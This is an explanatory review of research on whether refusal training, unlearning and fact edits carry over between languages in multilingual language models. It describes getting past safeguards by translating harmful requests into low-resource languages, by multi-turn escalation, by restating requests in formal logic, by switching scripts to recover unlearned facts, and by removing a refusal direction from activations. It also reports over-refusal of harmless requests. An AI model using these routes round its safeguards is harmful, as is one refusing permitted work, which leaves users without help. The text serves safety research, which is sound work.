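# Whether refusals, unlearning and fact edits carry over between languages, and what this shows about how language models store knowledge

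## What does it mean to test shared storage by changing a model in one language?

A multilingual language model is a single neural network that reads and writes text in many languages. It learns facts from text in all of them, but researchers don't yet know whether it stores each fact once for all languages or separately for each. Inspecting the network directly gives only partial answers, so researchers often change a model in one language, the source language, and test it in another, the target language. If a change made through English text also appears in Hindi, the two languages probably rely on something shared within the model. The result also matters in practice, because a company that removes a private address from a model in English, or trains the model to refuse requests for weapons, usually wants the change to hold in every language its customers speak.

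*Beneath the Surface of Consistency* (Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers "London" when asked in English where Alan Turing was born, and "Londres" when asked in French. We would expect these matching answers if the model held one record of the birthplace and put it into English or French words at the end. But it may instead hold two records, one from English text and one from French, which match because both texts were true. The paper calls the agreement between answers consistency, and distinguishes it from the sharing of an underlying representation.

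Networks that don't process language can also produce the same output through different internals. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compared two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. One came from an open-ended evolutionary search and the other from conventional training on the finished picture, and their neurons build up the picture in radically different ways. Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, produced a bilingual version of the problem by training tiny models from scratch on the births and deaths of invented people, written in two artificial languages. Every model recalled more than 99% of the facts when asked in the language of the training text, but when asked in the other language, accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the model. Scores within one language therefore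 could not identify the models that would do well across languages. Those models had merged their internal representations of the two languages early in training.

### Three hypotheses and their predictions

Suppose an editor changes the model, using only English text, so that it names Vienna as Turing's birthplace. What should happen when a user asks in French where Turing was born?

If storage is shared, the model holds one internal record of the fact, and several languages use it. The French answer should then become "Vienne", even though the editor never supplied a French sentence. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, call this supposed common store an interlingua and point out that, if it exists, transfer should follow automatically from the edit. The simplest form of the hypothesis also predicts that an edit made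 in French should carry over to English just as well.

Separate storage means that the model keeps an independent record of the same fact for each language. After the English edit, it would then answer "Vienna" in English but still answer "Londres" in French. One reason to expect separate storage is Kumar and colleagues' argument that conventional training tends to split one concept into redundant pieces, which the network uses in different contexts. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which restates the argument, few of the representations that solve a given problem use a single reusable version of a concept.

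The remaining possibility is that languages share a core of stored knowledge but also have their own parts. A change to the core should then reach every language, a change to the English part should stay in English, and a change to some of each should carry over partially. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, tried to change the core and the language-specific parts separately. They estimated which part of a model's weights for a set of facts was common to all the languages they tested. When they removed that part, the model lost the facts in every language. Removing only the part specific to one language caused a loss that stayed largely in that language.

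Psychologists have drawn a similar division for people. In the revised hierarchical model of bilingual memory, summarised in *The Role of Language Proficiency in False Memory*, each language has its own store of words, and both stores connect to one store of concepts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked whether there is a separate "French Claude" or some cross-lingual core, and found internal features that English, French and Chinese share.

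The mixed hypothesis is weak as a scientific claim because almost any partial result fits it. A transfer of 30% does little to support it unless someone has identified the core independently, as Lizzo and Heck tried to do. One hypothesis also need not hold for a whole model. *Tracing the Roots of Facts in Multilingual Language Models* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) examined which neurons in multilingual BERT, an early multilingual model, were active as it completed a sentence about where William Pitt the Younger worked. The patterns were similar in English and German, and in Indonesian and Malay, but differed between the two pairs. It therefore makes sense to apply these hypotheses to one fact in one pair of languages at a time. Even then, a change can fail to transfer for reasons unrelated to where the model stores the fact.

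### Tokens, layers and weights

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list, and turns each token into a long row of numbers. These rows pass through a stack of layers. Each layer adjusts them based on the surrounding text, and the last layer's output is used to predict the next token. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each piece of text.

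A model processes every language with the same weights, so the test is whether a French question and its English translation produce activations similar enough that changing the weights behind one answer also changes the other. This may vary by layer. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports nearly identical representations across languages, with the processing that produces a particular language emerging in the later layers.

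Script matters because it determines which tokens the network receives. Tokenizers, which cut text into tokens, use lists built from strings that are frequent in the training text. A well-known name in Latin letters may need only a token or two, while the same name in a rarer script breaks into many. *Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Pravin and colleagues, 2026) found that names in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, split into about three times as many tokens as their Latin forms. The two spellings of "Turing" share few or no tokens, so the model has to learn that both refer to the same man.

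A model's familiarity with a name's spelling seems to matter more than how many tokens the name takes up. Gopal and colleagues asked models whether two names belonged to the same person. For Qwen2.5-7B, automatically converting names into Latin letters cut their average length from 16.5 tokens to between 7.7 and 10.4 but did not reliably improve the answers. Using the conventional Latin spelling instead raised performance to the level for names in Latin script.

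In a stricter experiment, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of tokens. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* describes models trained on two copies of English with the same words, grammar and token boundaries. The second copy used different token numbers, so the model saw two languages with no token in common. Facts that appeared in one copy gave no measurable help with questions in the other. Separate storage can therefore arise without any difference in grammar or culture. Real languages usually share some tokens, such as those for numerals and names, and how well facts transfer between them varies accordingly. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) found that accuracy in the reasoning models it examined was 13% lower when the language of the question and the fact's language of origin used different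 scripts. The gap was not statistically significant when the two languages shared a script.

### Refusal training, unlearning and fact editing

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Developers train it further on such requests paired with refusals, or reward it for refusing. Much of the training material may be in English. They then measure the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model still answers. To test transfer, they send the same requests in another language and compare the rates. The training changes how the model responds but doesn't necessarily remove anything it has learned. A model that declines to explain how to make a poison may still store the relevant chemistry.

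Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, define it using a forget set, which contains the facts to remove, and a retain set, which contains comparable facts to keep. Unlearning succeeds if the model behaves as if it had never trained on the forget set. To know what that behaviour would look like, researchers often first teach a model facts about invented authors and then try to remove some of those facts.

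Unlearning a fact in one spelling of a language can leave it almost fully accessible in another. Skow and colleagues used Hindi questions spelled in Latin letters to make a model unlearn facts, such as the genre in which an invented author writes. The probability of the right answer fell from 0.538 to below 0.001 in that spelling, but only from 0.984 to 0.955 when the same question was written in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Skow and colleagues suggest that unlearning methods block particular routes to a fact and leave its meaning in place.

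A fact edit is a small change to a model's weights meant to replace one stored fact with another. The methods that Verma and colleagues study treat part of a layer as a lookup memory. The subject of a question, here Turing, produces a row of activations *k*, the key. A table of weights *W* turns the key into another row, *v* = *Wk*, the value, which carries information about the answer. The editor calculates a new value *v*\* that leads the model to output "Vienna", and adds a correction Δ*W* such that (*W* + Δ*W*)*k* = *v*\*. Everything in this calculation comes from the source language, so whether the edit carries over to French depends partly on whether the French question produces a similar key. Verma and colleagues caution that the layer an editor changes need not be the layer where the model stores the fact.

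Unlearning and editing thus target knowledge, while refusal training targets a behaviour that has to cover thousands of different requests. If refusals carry over from English to Swahili, that is evidence that the two languages share a mechanism for recognising and declining harmful requests, but it is only weak evidence that they share a record of Turing's birthplace. Lizzo and Heck similarly caution that conversational norms and procedural knowledge may not follow the structure they found for facts.

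### The transfer rate

The transfer rate expresses how much of the change in the source language also appears in the target language:

transfer rate = change in the target language ÷ change in the source language

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English and 80 of the same 100 in Hindi. Researchers then use English text to make the model unlearn the facts, and it now gets 10 right in English and 60 in Hindi. The score fell by 80 in English and by 20 in Hindi, so the transfer rate is 20 ÷ 80, or 25%. The rate would be near 100% if the two languages fully shared storage and near zero if the model stored the facts separately for each.

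Published measures differ in what they count, and a percentage from one study does not translate directly into another's. Ifergan and colleagues take the edits that succeeded in the source language and compute the share that produce the same new answer in the target language. By that measure, sharing was strongest between languages with a common script. Skow and colleagues work with probabilities. They compute the access that remains after unlearning as

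*R* = (*p*<sub>U</sub> − *p*<sub>O</sub>) ÷ (*p*<sub>F</sub> − *p*<sub>O</sub>)

where *p* is the probability of the right answer in the unlearned model (U), in the model before unlearning (F), and in a comparison model that never trained on the forget set (O). The amount removed is 1 − *R*. The comparison model matters because even a model that never met a fact gives the right answer some probability by guessing.

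A low rate can also mean that the target language is hard to change. Researchers can check this by comparing the result with native edits, which are made directly in the target language. If native edits in Hindi succeed 50% of the time and English edits carry over to Hindi 40% of the time, the English edits work 80% as often as native ones. Gaber and colleagues apply the same reasoning to learning. They estimate how much accuracy a model gains in one language from each exposure to a fact in the other, and divide that by the gain from each exposure in the same language. A score of 100% means that reading a fact in Arabic improves accuracy on English questions as much as reading it in English does.

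### Entanglement between languages and damage to other knowledge

Entanglement is the degree to which changing one thing in a network unavoidably changes another. Here, the two things are the same fact in two languages. If nobody can change Turing's birthplace as a model stores it in English without also changing it in Hindi, the languages are fully entangled for that fact. The transfer rate is appealing because it might measure this dependence.

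Kumar and colleagues use "entangled" differently, to describe a fault. They call a network entangled when functions that should be independent interfere with one another, as when the neurons that change hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage in the background. Their ideal network represents each concept once and keeps unrelated concepts apart. If Turing's birthplace were edited in such a network, the new answer would also appear in Hindi, while Ada Lovelace's birthplace would stay the same. A strong link between languages is therefore compatible with keeping unrelated facts apart, and whether an edit damages those facts is a different question.

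A raw transfer rate combines selective transfer with general damage. In the example above, the model lost 20 of the targeted facts in Hindi. Suppose it was also tested on 100 comparable facts that it should have kept, and it lost 12 of the 80 it had originally answered correctly in Hindi but none in English. General damage could then account for 12 of the 20 targeted facts lost, leaving a selective transfer rate of 8 ÷ 80, or 10%. *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) found that strong forgetting across languages is frequently unselective, so this correction is often needed.

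Edits are less exposed to this problem, because a damaged model may well stop answering "Londres" but is unlikely to start answering "Vienne" by accident. Ifergan and colleagues still tested their edited models on unrelated facts the models had known before. Average accuracy stayed above 70%, so the edits may have done some damage.

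## Do refusals trained mostly in English hold in other languages?

In 2023, GPT-4 complied with just under 1% of harmful requests in English, but with 53% of the same requests in Zulu and 43% in Scots Gaelic. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) translated the 520 harmful instructions in the AdvBench benchmark into twelve languages with Google Translate, translated GPT-4's replies back into English, and judged by hand whether each reply engaged with the request. In the eight high- and mid-resource languages, the compliance rate ranged from 0.6% in Italian to 13.3% in Bengali.

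The paper also gives a combined rate of 79% for low-resource languages. This is the rate for an attacker who tries each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and needs only one translation to work. The four separate rates average 35%. The combined rate is useful for judging the risk of misuse, but judging whether refusals carry over to a particular language requires the separate rates.

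Many of GPT-4's replies neither refused the request nor helped with it. It repeated phrases, explained what a computer virus is instead of acting on the request, took "script" to mean the text of a play, or only translated the request into English. Yong and colleagues labelled such replies unclear. None of the replies in English were unclear, compared with 30% in Zulu and about two thirds in Hmong and Guarani.

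Unclear replies lower the compliance rate but are not refusals. GPT-4 complied with 29% of requests in Hmong and 43% in Scots Gaelic, but it refused fewer than 5% in Hmong and 45% in Scots Gaelic. Excluding unclear replies, it complied with 86% in Hmong and 49% in Scots Gaelic. The low compliance rate in Hmong is therefore poor evidence that safety training carried over. It is more likely that the rate was low because GPT-4 wrote Hmong badly or Google Translate garbled the requests. Yong and colleagues did not try to separate these causes.

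Their results also can't give a transfer rate, because calculating one requires the compliance rate in each language before safety training, and they had only the finished model.

### Compliance in newer models

Translating a harmful request is now rarely enough to make a commercial model comply. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3, with harmful requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. When each request was a single translated message, only DeepSeek's compliance rate exceeded 10%, reaching 17.4% in isiZulu and 13.0% in Kiswahili.

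All seven models gave harmful replies least often in English, but the effect of language on harmful replies was not statistically significant (p = 0.089). Marx and Dunaiski kept only the 47 requests with the best machine translations, so one request moves a model's rate by about two percentage points, and the test could easily miss a real gap of several points. Language did have a clear effect on the mix of replies when they counted unrelated and nonsensical ones separately, much as it had with GPT-4.

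Longer conversations, in which the user works towards the harmful request over several messages, succeeded far more often in every language. In English, compliance ranged from 53% to 84% depending on the model. When native speakers corrected the opening message and continued the conversation themselves, the average rate rose by about 12 points in isiXhosa and 13 in isiZulu. Human testers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, where they had no translation to correct. Much of the gain therefore probably came from people adapting to what the model wrote, though Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor.

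Open-weight models, which anyone can download, have had much larger gaps between languages. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages with 200 plain requests from the HarmBench benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 complied with 1.5% to 6% of requests, depending on the language, and GPT-4o with 3% to 8%. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B complied with 6% in English and 54% in Bengali, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, also open-weight, complied with 2% in English and 39.5% in Swahili.

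English often became the less safe language when Atil and colleagues applied a published jailbreak method that restates requests in formal logic. Llama 8B then complied with 74% of requests in English and only 30.5% in Bengali. The Bengali rate was also well below the rate for plain Bengali requests, so the restatement seems to have made the model less able to answer. Its Bengali may have been too weak for it to understand the restated requests. The rates count only unsafe replies, so they don't show whether the model refused the other requests or failed to understand them.

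By October 2026, some open models had almost no gap in refusals between English and other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) expanded the HarmBench requests into 60 languages. Qwen3.5-27B complied with fewer than 1% of them, both in English and on average in translation. Olmo-3.1-32B went from 0% in English to 13.7% in translation, while Llama-3.3-70B complied more often in English (13%) than in translation (5.3%). The translated versions also replace some of the harmful terms with others of the same type, so language isn't the only difference, but English is evidently not the safest language for every model.

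A model can also have a low compliance rate because it refuses too much. To check for this, Neuwinger and colleagues paired the harmful requests with harmless ones in nearly the same wording. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, complied with under 1% of the harmful requests but refused 32% of the harmless ones. Human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked, so the true rate of mistaken refusals is probably lower than 32%. Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% of the harmless requests, so its low compliance with harmful ones is much better evidence that it recognises harm across languages.

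Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model, pools its results for harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, so it doesn't show how the rate of harmless replies varies by language. None of the seven is a low-resource language. When Anthropic tested the model without any product instructions, 94.67% of replies were harmless. If each language supplied a seventh of the requests, this average could mean similar rates in all seven, or perfect scores in six and 63% in the other.

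In June 2026, Anthropic pooled results from the same seven languages, and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.94%. Comparing scores between system cards is risky because Anthropic revises its tests. For example, Fable 5's score in the consumer app was 98.51% in the June card and 99.54% in the September card. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports results by category of disallowed content. Its test conversations come from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't describe ordinary use.

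### Unknown training languages

If a model's rate of compliance with harmful requests in isiZulu falls from 50% to 5% between two versions, its refusals may have carried over from English. The developer may instead have added isiZulu examples to the safety training, which would not require any transfer between languages. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened. OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 learned low-resource languages, and Anthropic's account of Fable 5.1's training describes a proprietary mix of data without listing the languages of its safety training. Yong and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, so the company had the information and a reason to add safety examples in low-resource languages.

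A separate filter can produce the same improvement without any change to the model. Companies often use a second, smaller model to check requests or replies and block harmful ones. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes filters trained on between two and twelve languages and tested on twenty. They performed about as well in languages they hadn't been trained on as in those they had, and most of the benefit came from going from two training languages to four. Atil and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could detect harmful replies well, although their defences worked better for some languages and models than others. If a filter blocks a request in isiZulu, this may well reflect transfer between languages, but within the filter rather than the model.

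A system prompt, the general instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can also reduce harmful replies. With the system prompt from Anthropic's consumer app, Fable 5.1's harmless rate rose from 94.67% to 99.53%, a drop of about nine tenths in harmful replies. Both tests used the same weights, and Anthropic had switched off its additional production safeguards for both. An outsider who compared an older model without a system prompt to a newer model with one could mistake the prompt's effect for better safety training.

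A newer model may also understand isiZulu better and so recognise a harmful request that its predecessor would have misread. English safety training would then carry over to isiZulu more fully, but only because the model had learned more isiZulu. For these reasons, the fall in compliance since 2023 is good for users but is only weak evidence about what languages share inside a model.

### Safety tuning with English examples only

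Researchers can avoid most of these problems by doing the safety training themselves. They choose a model whose weights are public, tune it on English examples alone, and measure its behaviour in other languages before and after.

Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, tested whether training models in English to avoid toxic text, such as insults and threats, also works in other languages. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other. They trained on 24,576 English prompts, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation. The tuned models then continued about 1,000 provocative prompts in 17 languages, 25 times each.

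For mGPT, a small multilingual model, the average chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. It also fell in every other model Li and colleagues tested, though not as far; for Llama 3 8B, it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. One likely reason is that they tuned all the weights of the smallest models but trained fewer than 2% as many parameters in the larger ones.

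General damage to the models probably doesn't explain these results. The tuned models wrote somewhat less fluently, but when Li and colleagues tested BLOOM 7.1B on knowledge and reasoning in four languages, its scores barely changed. They also found a plausible mechanism. They used English text to identify 36 of mGPT's 196,608 neurons that promote toxic words, often in several languages. When they suppressed these neurons without any tuning, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. At least part of what produces toxic text in mGPT is therefore shared between languages.

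English tuning reduced toxicity most in languages close to English, such as Spanish, Dutch and German, and least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. Li and colleagues measured how reliably mGPT's internal representation of a sentence could be matched to that of its English translation. The more reliable the match, the larger the reduction in that language (r = 0.73). But the four languages with the smallest reductions also had the least text in mGPT's training data, so the correlation doesn't show whether similarity to English or the amount of training text matters more. Their toxicity scorer doesn't support low-resource languages, where earlier work had found the largest failures of refusal.

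Toxicity may also be an easier case than refusal, because a model may only need to avoid certain words and ideas to write less toxic text. Refusal requires it to recognise what a request is for, and a harmful request, such as one for a poison recipe, can be worded politely.

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani tested whether refusals trained in English carry over to other languages in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026). They started with two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in which other developers had disabled refusals by removing the refusal direction, the direction in a model's activations that separates refusing from answering. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) examines this direction in Bashkir, Belarusian and Tajik. Krasnodębska and colleagues then trained the models with direct preference optimization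 (DPO) on 2,889 harmful English requests, each with a refusal as the preferred reply, and tested them on 1,400 new requests in each of twelve European languages.

Average compliance fell from 59.4% to 2.5% in the 8B model and from 67.9% to 5.1% in the 70B model. Most of the remaining compliance in the 70B model was in languages with less training data. The table gives the model's compliance rates in seven of the twelve languages and two measures of how much of the English change carried over.

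| Language | Compliance before | Compliance after English tuning | Transfer rate | Share of initial compliance removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.1% | 0.05% | 100% | 99.9% |
| German | 49.8% | 1.4% | 60% | 97% |
| Polish | 88.9% | 2.1% | 107% | 98% |
| Slovak | 72.1% | 13.5% | 72% | 81% |
| Slovenian | 73.3% | 19.8% | 66% | 73% |
| Lithuanian | 50.4% | 8.2% | 52% | 84% |
| Latvian | 57.3% | 7.5% | 61% | 87% |

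German has a lower transfer rate than Slovenian, even though the tuned model complied with almost no requests in German and a fifth of them in Slovenian. This is because German compliance started lower and had less far to fall. Polish compliance started higher and had further to fall, so its transfer rate exceeds 100%. The share of initial compliance removed is a better guide when languages start from such different levels, and by that measure Slovenian is clearly the weakest of the seven.

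Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only tuning is insufficient. The 70B model's results in Slovak and Slovenian support this conclusion, but the 8B model's results are harder to reconcile with it. The 8B model's average compliance was 2.5% after English-only tuning and 3.5% after tuning on all twelve languages. Multilingual tuning lowered the 70B model's average to 0.5%, but the multilingual set had twelve times as many examples, so the gain may come partly from the amount of data and not only from the added languages.

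They also tuned copies of the 8B model on one language at a time, which gives a baseline similar to a native edit. After tuning on English examples, the model complied with 6.2% of requests in Latvian, compared with 8.1% after tuning on Latvian examples. English tuning also did better than native tuning in Polish, Slovak and Lithuanian, and slightly worse in Czech and Slovenian. Transfer was much weaker in the opposite direction. After tuning on Latvian, the model still complied with 35% of requests in English.

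This asymmetry counts against a single refusal mechanism that all languages use in the same way. One explanation is that the models understand English better and so learn a more general lesson from English examples. Another is that the few thousand English examples restored an old ability instead of creating a new one. Meta had already trained these models to refuse, and removing one internal direction may not have erased everything they had learned. A cleaner test would start from a model with no safety training.

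After English-only tuning, the 8B model's share of replies in the language of the question also dropped by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The compliance rate doesn't measure this change, and some of the refusals that seemed to carry over may have been in English. Such refusals would still protect against misuse, but the tuning may have taught the model to switch to English as well as to refuse.

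A model can learn to refuse in a language without safety examples in that language, at least when it is trained on such examples in several others. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) reports that safety tuning Llama-3.1-8B on all but one of a set of languages also improved its safety in the language left out. Neuwinger and colleagues tuned models on refusals and harmless answers in 44 languages and found gains in other languages that were close to the gains in those 44. Neither experiment shows that training in English alone would have been enough.

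The harmless requests in Neuwinger and colleagues' pairs also show whether such gains are selective, as a retain set does in unlearning. In Olmo-3-7B, the first stage of tuning cut average compliance across languages from 21.5% to 4.3%, but mistaken refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 28.4%, so part of the improvement may have come from a general reluctance to answer. The result for Llama-3.1-8B is clearer. After both stages of tuning, its compliance fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while mistaken refusals rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%.

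## Why can refusals fail in a language that shares the refusal mechanism?

Krasnodębska and colleagues found that refusals carried over well from English to Latvian but poorly from Latvian to English. Each language may have its own refusal mechanism, or all languages may share one but trigger it to different degrees. One way to find out is to disable refusals inside a model, using a calculation based on text in a single language, and see in which other languages the model stops refusing.

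For the calculation, researchers give the model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, record its activations at the end of each request, and average each set. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

*r* = average activation on harmful requests − average activation on harmless requests

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common. What remains should include the signal that makes the model refuse, but it may also include other differences, such as the topics of the requests. Researchers therefore have to test whether the direction affects refusals. They measure how far each activation *x* extends along the direction and subtract that part:

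*x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *r̂*) *r̂*

where *r̂* is *r* scaled to length 1. If an activation were just the pair (3, 4) and the refusal direction ran along the first axis, the result would be (0, 4). If the model now answers harmful requests that it used to refuse, its refusals depended on this direction. Researchers can also add the direction to the activations, to see whether it is enough to produce a refusal. Arditi and colleagues had shown in 2024 that removing a single direction could disable refusals in English.

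### Removing an English direction in other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, extended the test to 14 languages, including German, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They computed the refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, then tested models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families on 572 other harmful requests, translated into each language with Google Translate.

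Before the English refusal direction was removed, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Removing it raised compliance substantially in every language and every model. Even in Yoruba, where compliance was already high, Gemma 2 9B's rate rose from 57% to 87%.

Removing the direction cut Llama's refusal rate in English from 99% to 2% but lowered its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, only from 68.5 to 68.0, so general damage to the model doesn't explain the lost refusals. Two other directions, computed the same way but at different points in the network, left refusal rates of 100% and 55% when removed. However, the compliance figures include some harmless replies. With the direction removed, Gemma answered a Korean request for a campaign to shame overweight people by writing a campaign for body acceptance.

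Wang and colleagues also computed refusal directions from German, Chinese and Thai, and removing any one of them brought compliance close to 90% or higher in all the languages where the model had reliably refused. If Thai had a refusal mechanism of its own, the model should have kept refusing in Thai after losing a direction computed from German. These languages therefore very probably share at least one component that refusals need. This is compatible with the lopsided results of safety training, because those results depend on what a model learns from a set of examples, whereas removing a direction tests what a finished model uses to refuse.

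Wang and colleagues argue that Llama complied with most harmful requests in Yoruba because models separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English, even though the refusal direction is much the same in every language. They measured this separation with the silhouette score, which compares how close each activation is to its own group and to the other group. A score near 1 means the two groups are tight and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap.

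| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Gemma 2 9B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.496 | 0.4% | 0.306 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.218 | 1.4% | 0.288 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.227 | 3.1% | 0.283 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.241 | 4.5% | 0.276 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.317 | 56.6% | 0.230 |

Gemma's results fit the explanation well, since it complied more often where the separation was weaker. Llama's results don't fit, because it separated harmful from harmless requests better in Yoruba than in German but complied with more than twenty times as many harmful requests in Yoruba. Qwen2.5 7B showed the same mismatch. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Yoruba activations form compact groups, which raises the separation score even when the groups lie close together. Alternatively, the separation may be real but not lead the model to refuse.

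A further experiment supports the idea that refusals fail because of where the requests' activations lie. Wang and colleagues took harmful requests in six languages other than English and calculated the difference between the average activation for requests the model had refused and the average for those it had answered. When they added this difference to the activations of the answered requests, the model refused at least 75% of them in every language. The model could evidently still refuse in these languages, though Yoruba was not among them.

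### Languages with few refusals to remove

Yoruba was the only one of the 14 languages with very weak refusals, so it could have been a special case. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with three more languages. The unmodified model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Ivanova computed refusal directions from four of these languages and removed each in turn. The table gives the resulting compliance rates.

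| Language tested | No change | English direction removed | Belarusian direction removed | Bashkir direction removed | Tajik direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 99.8% | 93.2% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% | 43.9% | 71.9% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 89.5% | 72.2% | 88.6% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 96.5% | 84.6% | 92.0% |

Removing the English direction raised compliance by 75 points in Belarusian but by only 7 in Tajik. It would be a mistake to conclude that Tajik barely uses the direction. The model already complied with 92% of Tajik requests, so the rate could not have risen by more than 8 points. Ivanova corrects for this by dividing the increase by the largest increase possible:

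corrected effect = (compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (100% − compliance before)

By this measure, the English direction had an effect of almost 1 in Belarusian, 0.89 in Tajik and 0.81 in Bashkir. Most of the refusals that the model still made in Tajik and Bashkir depended on the same direction as its English ones. But the correction magnifies noise when the model makes few refusals to begin with. The Tajik figure is based on about 46 refusals out of 572 requests, so a few misjudged replies could change it noticeably.

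Adding the direction avoids this problem, because compliance that starts at 92% can fall a long way. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 92% to 43% in Tajik, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 25% to 1% in Belarusian. The model can therefore refuse in all three languages if the signal is strong enough. However, these figures cover only harmful requests, so compliance may have fallen partly because the model now refuses almost any request.

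The Bashkir and Tajik directions were much less effective. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and made the model refuse more often in Bashkir. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very weak refusals do not reliably control refusals in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, which is 63% of the possible increase.

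A poor result with a Bashkir direction is also weak evidence about whether Bashkir shares the refusal mechanism. If the model refuses few Bashkir requests, the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless requests may mostly reflect something other than refusal. The similarity between the Bashkir and English directions also depends on the layer. Ivanova compared them at layer 30, where they were almost unrelated, but they were most alike at around layers 35 to 40.

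In this model, the separation between harmful and harmless requests followed nearly the same order across languages as refusals did: 0.356 in English, 0.169 in Belarusian, 0.085 in Yoruba, 0.065 in Tajik and 0.046 in Bashkir. This supports Wang and colleagues' explanation better than their own results for Llama do. Translation errors may account for some of the pattern, though, because a model may not recognise a garbled request as harmful. Ivanova checked the machine translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, which helped least with Bashkir.

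### Recognising harm and acting on it

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to recognise the harm and then produce a refusal. Suppose a model uses the same refusal mechanism in all languages and refuses every request it recognises as harmful, but recognises 95% of harmful requests in English and only 30% in Yoruba. If it complied with every request before safety training, the training reduced compliance with harmful requests by 95 percentage points in English and 30 in Yoruba. The transfer rate is then 32% (30/95), even though both languages share the refusal mechanism.

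Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave evidence in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that recognizing harm and refusing are distinct inside a model, though they did not compare languages. They computed a harmfulness direction from activations at the last token of the user's request, and a refusal direction from activations at the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests, so that test alone could not distinguish the two.

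In one experiment, researchers appended a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". A model can therefore become more likely to refuse a request without changing whether it classifies the request as harmful.

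A model might recognise that a request in Yoruba is harmful and still comply. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, argue that this is usually why refusals fail in low-resource languages. They tested three models in 23 languages. The average refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in ten high-resource languages but 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

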